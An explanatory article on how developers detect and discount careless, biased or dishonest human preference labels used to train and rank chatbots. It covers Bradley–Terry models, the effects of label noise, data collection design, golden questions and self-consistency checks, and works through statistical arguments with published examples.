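# Detecting and discounting unreliable human feedback when there is no answer key

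## What unreliable feedback is when no answer key exists

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the answers. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers then train a model on many thousands of these choices, or use them to rank competing models. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI, summarize what each user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Some human judgments of chatbot answers are careless, random, biased or dishonest. Developers usually can't find the bad ones by checking them against an answer key, because most questions about which of two answers is better don't have one.

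Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints two short poems about a goldfish side by side, both written by GPT-4.5. One begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the other "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for each sentence to start with the letter g, and anyone can check that only the first poem complies. If the prompt were just "Write me a short poem about a goldfish" and someone picked the second poem, nothing in the two texts would show whether that choice was wrong. Lambert considers the second poem weaker, but that is one more opinion. The stored record would be the same whether the person read both poems carefully and liked the second or clicked without reading.

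### From one choice to a trained model

A *rater* is the person who judges, an *item* is a prompt with its two answers, and a *label* is the recorded judgment. A *pairwise comparison* is a label that records which of the two answers is better. Raters often get a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce it to A or B before training. Both answers may be wrong, since the label only records which one the rater judged better.

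To learn from such choices, developers need a model of how they come about. The standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each answer a score and lets the gap between the scores set the odds. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the first poem has a score of 2 and the second a score of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the first. About 27 raters in 100 will therefore pick the lower-scoring poem even when nothing has gone wrong. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

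*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two standard uses of the labels. In the first, a developer fits a *reward model*, a network that scores an answer to a prompt, so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model. An answer's score is instead the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed reference copy, multiplied by a constant. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley–Terry formula.

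In both cases, a label shifts the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model already gives that label. At a score gap of 3, a label for the favorite has weight 0.05 and a label against it has weight 0.95. A misclick on such an easy item therefore moves the model about twenty times as much as a correct click would.

### Three different things to recover

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training on noisy comparisons, assumes that every item has one hidden, noise-free preference. A rater's reliability is then a single number, the probability that one of their labels matches that preference. If seven of ten raters choose the first goldfish poem and three choose the second, then under this assumption either three of the labels are errors or seven are.

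Liu and colleagues instead assume that some share p of all people would prefer the first poem, and they treat a careful rater's label as a random draw from that population. Seven out of ten is then an estimate of p. No label is wrong on its own, but a rater's way of producing labels can be. In their model, a rater judges an item carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If the true split is 70 to 30 and a rater is careful half the time, that rater picks the first poem with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

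A developer may also want to learn each person's preference, so that a chatbot can adapt to its user. A detailed answer may suit one user and be too long for another. Here the nine other votes matter little, and a label is bad only if it misreports what the rater who gave it would want.

The same person can therefore count as reliable or unreliable, depending on what the feedback is meant to measure. Suppose a reader dislikes rhyme and consistently votes against it. If a single correct preference exists and favors rhyme, the reader is unreliable. If the target is the population's average preference, the reader is a legitimate part of the minority share. If the target is personal preference, the reader is an excellent rater. Meanwhile, someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will look accurate on every item where that answer is the popular one.

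### How labels go bad

Raters who do not read what they are rating make the crudest errors. Some click at random, and others always pick the same side. Always picking the same side is easy to see in one rater's record but can disappear in an average across raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 items, and interpret this as low position bias. But a rater who always picks left and a rater who always picks right would cancel out in that mean.

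Other raters read the answers but misunderstand them or cannot judge them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who gave an answer that merely repeated the prompt 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. It also notes that one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Raters who cannot follow a program have to judge it by something else, such as length or tone, so the HelpSteer3 team asked for software engineering experience on coding items and a relevant degree on scientific ones. Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the form demands it, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues explain a person who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100.

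Some raters deliberately falsify their feedback. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies reports either choosing randomly or purposely picking the worst output. The contractor doubts that this makes much difference, since hundreds of others are rating too. That doubt is reasonable for averages over many raters. If one rater in a hundred inverts every choice, a 70–30 split becomes 69.6–30.4. But where only one rater sees each item, the inverted label is all the developer has for that item. Inverting also does twice the harm of choosing randomly, because a random choice still matches the honest one half the time.

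Several of these faults occurred together at Scale AI, a large supplier of human feedback. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an investigation by the magazine *Inc.* that drew on the company's internal documents. Subject experts were supposed to staff "Bulba Experts", a program for training Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, its contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam: gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that nobody verified degrees, that spammers often still got paid, and that some came back through a VPN after the company had caught them. Scale AI disputed the account and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The case shows that paying for experts doesn't guarantee getting them, but it gives no error rate for preference labels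 because much of the spam was written text rather than comparisons.

### What a label can be checked against

Without an answer key, a developer can compare a label with another answer from the same rater, answers from other raters, or an answer from a model or person the developer trusts. None of these comparisons directly measures whether the label is wrong.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examines human preferences over the movements of a simulated robot hand, a rare case where an answer key exists because the simulator supplies the true reward. The preferences contradicted that reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, which is worse than chance. Inattention alone would push the error rate toward 50% but not past it, so these raters may well have been judging something other than the reward. Without the true reward for comparison, their majority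 view would have been taken as correct.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which response they themselves would prefer to receive, then asked ten of them again about the same items three days later. The ten chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first said "slightly better". As a rough guide, if each choice independently matched a settled preference 80% of the time, two choices would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, and this check misses raters who misread the instructions the same way both times.

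Published figures for agreement between human raters range from poor to excellent, largely because studies measure different things. *TaP* (2025) reports that raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 items with ties allowed. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But they collected three to five labels per item, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped items on which even those three were far apart, so the figure describes the cleaned data rather than the raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) looked at unfiltered labels in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd raters and two screened experts judged every item. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Even on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd raters did too, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and named opposite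 winners 9.2% of the time. On this evidence, hiring better-qualified raters does not produce one agreed answer.

**A model.** Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable label errors, over five common datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
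| UltraFeedback | an AI model | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.44% |

These figures are estimates, and nobody checked the flagged labels one by one. Pan and colleagues score each answer on its own, and an answer that won its comparison may still be poor, which could explain part of the high figures. The low figure for UltraFeedback shows only that an AI model's labels are easy to predict. A model is also not a neutral judge, since all three AI judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

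### What noise does to the trained model

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the damage from wrong labels by building an artificial answer key. The models are small by today's standards, and the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T5-XXL, on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, T5-Large, generated eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They used the large model's scores to label every pair correctly, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels by flipping them purely at random, flipping them more often where the two scores were close, or adding random error to the scores. They then trained the small model on the corrupted labels with DPO and counted how often its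 new answers beat those of the same model before this training, according to the large model's scores.

The experiments used dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of bad labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The kind of noise made no significant difference.

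Simple arithmetic explains much of this shape. If a fraction e of labels flips at random, the better answer's lead shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original size, so 80% of it remains at 10% noise, 40% at 30% noise, and 10% at 45% noise. The number of labels needed to detect the lead grows roughly with the inverse square of the share that remains, so 30% noise requires about six times as many labels as clean data, and 45% noise about a hundred times as many.

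Gao and colleagues also wrote that 20–40% of the comparisons in use are noisy. Later work repeats this figure, and Cao and colleagues cite it for pairs that "may be corrupted or inconsistent". The figure measures disagreement rather than verified mistakes. In the list of rates behind it, the only one for human raters is 19–37%, on the MT-Bench benchmark, and the others are for reward models and AI judges. Estimated noise rates also depend heavily on the method used to measure them. In one entry on the list, reward models disagree with 26.3% of the labels in the SHP dataset, far below the 47.77% that Cleanlab flagged in the same dataset.

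The experiment left out errors that consistently lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. More labels would therefore not average the inconsistency away, though this does not prove that the remaining raters were right.

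Unreliable feedback harms model rankings less than it harms training, but it can still change them. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by expert labels and by crowd labels and got the same order, because most item-level disagreements canceled out. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, Jha calculates an 86% chance that switching raters would change at least one model's rank.

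## Planning the collection: who rates what, and which questions are planted

Checks on human feedback compare labels with one another, so they depend on what the developer recorded during collection. If a dataset holds only prompts, answers and winners, nobody can tell later whether ten strange labels came from ten people or from one. Many developers buy their preference labels from outside suppliers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer expecting to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The buyer therefore needs to decide which fields to record, who rates what, and which questions to plant, if any, before the first batch arrives.

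### What to record

The most useful extra field is a rater identifier that stays the same across sessions. It lets a developer combine all of one person's ratings and see, for example, that they chose the left-hand answer 70 times out of 100. A rater with no preference for either side would choose left at least that often in about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 choices.

That calculation works only if the software randomly chooses which answer goes on the left and records the choice. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), in which 100 university students compared AI-written answers with real forum posts, shuffled the order separately for each item. Shuffling also limits the damage from someone who always clicks left. That person votes for each answer about half the time, which adds noise but doesn't favor one model or style.

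Software can log the time each judgment takes at no extra cost. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgment for 21 raters, after removing pauses longer than 30 seconds. But a short time is weak evidence of carelessness. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats speed as a sign of a strong preference, since people tend to choose faster when one answer is clearly better. It compares times only within groups, such as one rater's own labels, because some people are quicker than others. Times are therefore of little use without a rater identifier.

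In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters read pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and scored them on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one very fast rater, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady and whose labels did not skew the overall result. The steady pace is somewhat reassuring, but the lack of skew is less so, because one careless rater in a group may not move an average much either.

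Mouse tracking gives a more direct record of reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had three raters judge each of 1,000 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset while software logged which words they moved the mouse over. But even a careful rater may cover few words if one answer rambles on far too long and they reject it after a few lines.

Public datasets differ widely in how much of this they keep. The first three rows below come from a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who collected the Community Alignment dataset at Meta.

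| Dataset | Comparisons judged | Can labels be traced to a rater? | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | No | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | Yes | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| MultiPref | 41,844 | Yes | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 33,000 | Yes | 1 |
| Arena, 2025 | 140,000 | Only within a session | 1 |

MultiPref comes closest to what later checks need, since it also includes the time spent, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. LMSYS (2023), which then ran the site, released votes with an anonymized user ID and a timestamp for each. For the later release, LMArena (2025) lists a session ID but no user ID. About 70% of the votes LMArena analyzed were the first in their session, so a session averages roughly 1.4 votes, far too few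 to judge a voter's reliability.

### One label on many items, or many labels on few

Arena gets a wide variety of prompts by having visitors write their own, and a prompt almost never recurs with a different pair of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. The alternative is to have several people judge the same item.

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 labels, and every rater matches the preference being measured 80% of the time. The developer can buy one label on each of 10,000 items, with 80% of them right, or five labels on each of 2,000 items, with the majority right on 94%. For training a reward model, the single labels seem the better purchase. With 20% noise, the better answer's average lead shrinks to 60% of what it would be without noise, and a label's value is proportional to the square of that fraction. The 10,000 single labels are therefore worth about 3,600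 clean ones, while the 2,000 majority verdicts are worth about 1,560.

This calculation assumes that new items cost nothing beyond the label and that all raters are equally good. Neither is usually true. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) cites experiments by Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis that found repeated labels can have a considerable advantage. Collecting only one label per item also leaves no direct way to compare raters.

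A plan that gives some items to several raters and the rest to one rater each gets most of the benefits of both overlap and variety. If 50 raters give 200 labels each, and each uses 40 of them on items that five people see, the developer still covers 8,400 items and can compare every rater with four others on 40 items. Zhang and colleagues also used a mixture, in which raters judged answers to some prompts fixed in advance, for overlap, and to others they wrote themselves, for variety.

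### How many labels an item needs

Karger and colleagues worked out how few labels a buyer needs for a given error rate. In their model, every item has one right answer out of two, and a rater gives it with probability p, whatever the item. The buyer doesn't know anyone's p. For preferences, the right answer can be whatever most of the crowd would choose, a reading that the researchers offer themselves. They measure the quality of a crowd with one number:

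q = the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters

A rater who flips a coin has p = 0.5 and counts as 0, while a perfect rater counts as 1. If 30% of the raters are perfect and the rest flip coins, q is 0.3. If everyone is right 80% of the time, q is 0.36. A rater who is always wrong also counts as 1, because reversed answers are as informative as correct ones once you know they are reversed. The model therefore also requires the assumption that raters are, on average, right more often than wrong.

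If each rater judges at least 1 + 1/q items and the collection is large enough, the researchers' method keeps the error rate at or below ε with this many labels per item:

(32 / q) × ln(2 / ε)

They also proved a floor. For q up to 2/3, no method can guarantee that error rate for every crowd of quality q with fewer than

(1 / 2q) × ln(1 / 2ε)

If 30% of raters are perfect, the rest flip coins, and the target error is 5%, the guarantee requires about 390 labels per item and the floor is about four. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but the error for this crowd can be calculated directly. If the developer knew which raters were perfect, a mistake could happen only on an item labeled entirely by coin flippers, and then only half the time. With L labels per item, the error would be 0.5 × 0.7^L, which is 5.9% for six labels and 4.1% for seven. A plain majority vote, which counts every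 rater equally, needs nearly 30 labels to reach 5% because the average label is right only 65% of the time. A method that has to estimate who is reliable needs at least seven, and how close it gets to seven depends on how much it can learn about each rater.

If the share of perfect raters halves, the number of labels needed roughly doubles for the weighted method and quadruples for the majority vote. Weighting helps only when raters differ in accuracy. If everyone is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is as good as any other method.

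Finding out who is reliable also takes data. Weighting raters beats a majority vote only when (L − 1)(R − 1)q² is greater than 1, where L is the number of labels per item and R is the number of items each rater judges. With q = 0.3, three labels per item and five items per rater, the product is 0.72, so the developer might as well use a majority vote. Giving each rater 20 items instead raises it to 3.4 without requiring any more labels. Karger and colleagues tested their weighting method on 28 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who judged which of two colors was closer to a third. They estimated q at about 0.175, which put the threshold at around five labels per item. In practice, their method began to beat a majority vote at about eight.

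Preference data fit the model less well than color data do. If every rater is careful but every item splits people 70–30, each rater matches the majority 70% of the time and q is 0.16, lower than in the color experiment. More labels would then establish the majority view more firmly, but there would be no bad raters to find.

Karger and colleagues proved that, for the worst crowd of a given quality, sending extra raters only to items on which the first few disagreed reduces cost by at most a constant factor if raters take part once and don't return. A company with a stable workforce is better placed because it can find its reliable raters and give them more of the work, which is another reason to keep the rater identifier.

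### Random assignment and connected comparisons

Raters who pick their own work can look better or worse than they are. If one person takes the easy items and another the close calls, the first may agree with colleagues 95% of the time and the second 60%, even if they are equally careful. Random assignment gives everyone a similar mix of the two. It also justifies the assumption in Karger and colleagues' model that the raters on any one item are a random draw from the crowd.

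In their procedure, a developer who wants five labels on each of 1,000 items makes five copies of every item, shuffles all 5,000 copies and gives 50 to each of 100 raters. Some raters will get the same item twice, and the developer can swap the extra copy for another rater's item. Deliberate repeats, which test whether raters agree with themselves, need a separate calculation.

The comparisons must also connect all the models. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because only the gaps between scores enter the formula. LMArena therefore fixes one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measures the others from there. This works only if a chain of comparisons links every model to Mixtral. If raters compare models A and B only with each other, and C and D only with each other, adding 100 points to both C and D would fit the votes equally well, so the votes cannot show whether A is better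 than C. Arena does not need shared prompts because its votes have models in common.

Raters need to be linked by shared items too, because a group that shares none with the rest can only be judged against itself. Karger and colleagues point out that reversing every correct answer and every rater's reliability would produce the same labels, and that only the assumption that the crowd is better than chance rules this out. If the raters fall into separate groups, that assumption has to hold in each one. In a small group where most raters are wrong, the inferred answers would be reversed and the few good raters would be marked as bad.

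A single shared item can connect two otherwise separate groups of raters, but any comparison between the groups would then depend on a handful of labels. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied numerical estimates such as prices and showed that the error falls as the network of raters and items becomes harder to split in two. Large random networks are close to the best possible in this respect, so assigning items to raters at random is usually enough.

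### Golden questions

A golden question is an item planted among the ordinary ones to test raters, with an answer clear enough for that purpose. Lambert's goldfish prompt would make a good one, since anyone who picks the poem that doesn't follow the instruction about the letter g has probably not read the request. The instructed check is a cruder version, an explicit instruction on what to click, such as "Please select the first option".

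Such checks can remove a good deal of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other abnormal behavior. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of how long people take to select and rank words, was stricter and excluded anyone who missed even one golden question.

Most preference items have no rule like the letter g, so developers need another way to find clear cases. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that a golden question should have a nearly certain answer and the same format and source as the ordinary items.

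A planted question needs a fairly certain answer, because one that splits careful raters 50–50 can't separate them from coin flippers. The researchers give examples from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset that they consider too uncertain, such as two reasonable answers on the history of the bed. Even fairly clear questions can be unfair to careful raters if the pass rule is strict. If careful raters get each question right 95% of the time, only about 60% of them will get all ten right. At 99%, about 90% will. A coin flipper has less than one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right, but a one in four chance of passing a test with only two questions.

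Planted questions should look like the real ones because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested. "Please select the first option" has an unambiguous correct answer, but it is easy to spot, and a correct response shows only that the rater read that sentence.

To find suitable items in bulk, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model. If the model gives the first answer a probability P of being the better one, the certainty of the item is

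c = 2 × |P − 1/2|

A toss-up has c = 0, and an item with P = 95% has c = 0.9. The developer ranks the items by c and takes the top of the list, ideally with a person checking the candidates. The researchers tested this on six preference datasets. For most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of items, and two other reward models gave similar results. An item from that tenth may still be unsuitable as a golden question. If careful raters get each question right 90% of the time, a ten-question test that allows no mistakes would fail about 65% of those raters. In their own experiment, the researchers used only items with a probability above 99.99%.

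That experiment compared real golden questions with instructed checks. Ninety people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, each judged which of two answers was safer in nine items, two of which were tests. Half of them got two real golden questions. The other half got the same two items with a line added that told them which response to select. Everyone who passed both tests earned a bonus. The researchers then measured accuracy on the seven ordinary items:

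| Type of test | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real golden questions are better at picking out good raters. The direction is plausible, but the evidence is thin because each half of the experiment produced only 315 ordinary judgments. The difference between the two gaps is about four points, and its standard error would be about five even with the most favorable split between passers and failers. The researchers also chose the required answers to the instructed checks at random, so one check told raters to pick the more harmful response in a task about picking the safer one. Someone who stuck to the task would have failed that check. People who failed were still right more than 80% of the time, far above the 50% expected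 from random clicking, so a failed golden question is a reason to look more closely at a rater but does not prove that the rest of their work is worthless.

Each golden question uses a label that could have gone to an ordinary item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculated the best balance for numerical estimates. If the developer scores raters on golden questions alone, the best number is about the square root of the total each rater answers, or nine for someone who answers 100 questions. It rises to 15 if raters differ in how noisy they are as well as in their bias. If the developer also learns from agreement on ordinary items, a large project may need only one or two golden questions per rater. These numbers are at most a rule of thumb for preferences.

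### Where golden questions fail

Raters can learn to recognize planted questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that small pools of these questions lead to repeats, which raters then flag. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that cooperating raters can combine what they see to work out which questions are probably planted.

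Raters who compare notes will soon spot the golden questions if these repeat more often than ordinary items. Suppose that the 100 raters in the card example each get ten golden questions on top of their ordinary work. With a pool of 20, each golden question goes to 50 raters, while an ordinary item goes to five. The pool would need 200 questions for each to appear as rarely as an ordinary item. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred, which may be too few for a project of this size. If each ordinary item gets only one label, any question that two raters have both seen is suspicious.

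Golden questions also test only easy cases. The two criteria conflict here, because a question with a nearly certain answer isn't typical of a dataset full of close calls. Someone who always prefers the longer answer, or who can't follow the code they are judging, may do well on the obvious items but badly on the ones where the developer most needs a human opinion. The Prolific experiment can't rule this out, because its ordinary items were easy too. The researchers kept only those on which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, so the experiment shows only that people who fail clear questions do worse on other clear questions.

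Finally, using a reward model to select the questions introduces biases from the earlier labels it was trained on, including any errors most of those raters shared. If they liked confident, heavily formatted answers, the model's confidence may be highest on items where it scores such an answer above a plain one. A careful rater who prefers plain writing would then fail the test, and removing that rater would make the new data more like the old. Having a person check the candidate questions helps only if that person doesn't share the earlier raters' taste. Questions whose answers anyone can verify, like the one about the letter g, avoid this problem, but they test whether a rater noticed an instruction, not whether the rater can tell good writing from bad.

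## Checking whether raters agree with themselves

Golden questions work only where the answer is clear. On close calls, a developer can still ask the same rater again and check whether their judgment stays the same. This needs neither an answer key nor a second rater, and people with unusual tastes can pass as easily as anyone else. The developer can repeat the item unchanged, swap the order of the two answers, reword the content, or have the rater compare three answers in pairs and check whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

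### What each check catches

Repeating an item unchanged catches random clicking, because a rater who flips a coin matches their own earlier answer only half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find the worst cases. If the pass mark is 15 matches out of 20, about 2% of coin flippers pass, compared with 95% of raters who agree with themselves 86% of the time in the long run.

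Repeating a question unchanged doesn't catch raters who are consistent for a bad reason. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer or always picks the longer one gets a perfect score. Software that answers for the rater can pass too.

Swapping the answers exposes the left-clicker, whose agreement drops from 100% to zero. But a mismatch on a swapped repeat may also come from indecision, so a developer needs some repeats in each order. Suppose position alone decides a share s of a rater's choices, and on the other items the rater repeats the earlier choice with probability r. Then

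agreement without swapping = s + (1 − s) × r

agreement with swapping = (1 − s) × r

The share of items decided by position, s, is the rater's self-agreement without swapping the order of the options minus their self-agreement with swapping. If a rater agrees with themselves 90% of the time without swapping and 70% with it, position decided about 20% of the items. With 20 repeats of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 12 points, so a test this short can detect only a strong position bias.

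AI models often favor an option because of its position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined models choosing between two texts shown in both orders, and position decided 40% of the items in the median run. People seem less prone to this. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues had 530 people compare four chatbots in shuffled screen positions. Each position would get 25% of the first choices if position didn't matter, and the actual shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%.

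Rewording a question tests whether a rater responds to its meaning or to particular words. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject a pair in which one version asks whether a response is accurate and the other asks whether it is accurate and complete, because the second adds a criterion. Someone has to judge which versions are equivalent, and there is no answer key for checking that judgment.

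A developer can also check consistency by asking for the same judgment in two forms. The people in *PRISM-X* ranked the four chatbots and also scored each from 0 to 100. The chatbot they ranked first also got their highest score in 68.8% of trials, although they gave both answers in the same sitting about the same conversations. Some of the mismatches were probably near-ties. The same people looked much steadier when asked about their general views, but that test was easier because they only had to approve an old statement, not reproduce an old judgment. Two years after describing how they wanted AI to behave, 92% agreed that the description still fit, though 47% chose to edit it.

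The last check looks for circles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of them circular, so a coin flipper produces a circle 25% of the time. If a rater has a settled ranking but departs from it with probability e on each comparison, the chance of a circle is

(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e × (1 − e)

A rater who errs independently on 10% of comparisons will form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, in 9% of circle tests. The same rater would contradict themselves on 18% of ordinary repeats, so a circle test gives a weaker signal, and it takes three comparisons. Its advantage is that no question appears twice, so remembering an earlier answer doesn't help. It requires at least three answers to the same prompt and direct comparisons between them, since separate numerical scores can never form a circle.

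Even a careful rater may give circular preferences, choosing A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A because A is far too long.

The expected results for five kinds of rater, with sides assigned at random in the circle test, are:

| Rater | Agreement, same order | Agreement, swapped | Circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the left answer | 100% | 0% | 25% |
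| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the answer they think is worse | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows a settled ranking 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 9% |

The honest rater in the last row does worse on every check than the rater who only looks at length. A low self-consistency score can therefore justify a closer look at a rater, but a high score doesn't prove that the rater's judgments are good.

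### How many repeats it takes

Liu and colleagues turn repeats into an estimate of how careful a rater is. In their model, a rater takes a share η of the items seriously and flips a coin on the rest. Careful raters waver too, so the model includes a number δ for their instability, and a careful rater's two answers differ with probability δ/2. The chance that two answers to the same item match is then

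η × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) × 1/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Suppose δ is 0.1 and a developer wants to tell a good rater, who takes 95% of items seriously, from a mediocre one, who takes 80% seriously. The good rater will match on 92.75% of repeats and the mediocre one on 86%. To limit the error to 5% in each direction, the developer needs about

[1.645 × (0.259 + 0.347) / 0.0675]² ≈ 220 repeats

Here 0.0675 is the gap between the two rates, 0.259 and 0.347 are the standard deviations of a single match for the two raters, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail. A rater who gives only 200 labels in total can't supply that many repeats. With 20 repeats, the standard error for the mediocre rater is nearly eight points, more than the gap.

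The formula assumes that a rater is careful both times or careless both times. If carefulness varies independently from one occasion to the next, η² replaces η. The two rates become 90.6% and 78.8%, and about 95 repeats are enough. A match rate of 86% then implies that the rater takes about 89% of items seriously, rather than 80%.

The usual alternative is an expert audit, in which a trusted person judges some of the same items and the developer counts how often the rater agrees. Liu and colleagues give the chance of agreement as

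(1 + c̄η) / 2

The number c̄ is the average over items of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (pₑ − 1/2), where p is the share of people who prefer the first answer and pₑ is the chance that the expert does. It measures how clear the items are and how far the expert shares the population's taste. If about 77% of people favor the same answer on each item, and the expert has the same chance of favoring it, c̄ is 0.3. The good rater then agrees with the expert on 64.25% of items and the mediocre one on 62%. Telling them apart with the same 5% error rates takes about 5,000 audited items. Matching the repeat test's 220 would require c̄ = 0.9, which means raising both 77% figures to about 97%.

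Liu and colleagues also calculated how well the best possible audit could do if it used the true preference probability of every item. For three of their four datasets, even that audit would need 100 to 500 items per rater to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. They point out that a company able to pay experts to check that many items could have the experts do the labeling instead.

The case for repeats depends on raters' errors being inconsistent. If a careless rater always clicks left instead of choosing at random, repeats with the options in the same positions show perfect agreement, while an expert audit would still catch some of the bad labels. An expert can also notice that a rater has misread the instructions in the same way every time.

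The other assumption is that careful people rarely change their answers. Liu and colleagues chose the values of δ and simulated the errors, so their results don't show how stable real raters are. The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that raters are much less stable than assumed, since ten people chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons three days apart. If those ten took every item seriously, δ would be 0.64. Telling the good rater from the mediocre one would then take about 3,300 repeats, and most of the advantage over the audit would be gone. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could be nearly 80%, but that would still mean δ = 0.4 and about 1,000 repeats.

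### Carelessness and indecision look the same

Agreement on repeats depends only on the product η(1 − δ). A rater with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 matches on 86% of repeats, and so does one with η = 0.96 and δ = 0.25. The first rater ignores a fifth of the items, while the second reads nearly everything but often can't decide. More repeats would measure the agreement rate more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these two raters.

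Repeating both easy and hard items can help distinguish raters who answer at random from careful raters who are undecided. Those who answer at random contradict themselves equally often on both, while careful raters should waver mostly on close calls. In the three-day retest, people stuck to their choice in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first said "slightly better" and in 34 of the other 46. This suggests indecision, but the difference could be due to chance because the groups are so small.

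Developers also need to decide whether indecision is a fault. Ghafouri and colleagues consider someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts to have a weak preference that may be worth training on. If that person's choices are independent, any two of them will match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rater who never wavers but takes only a quarter of the items seriously has the same match rate. Removing everyone below 80% would exclude both raters.

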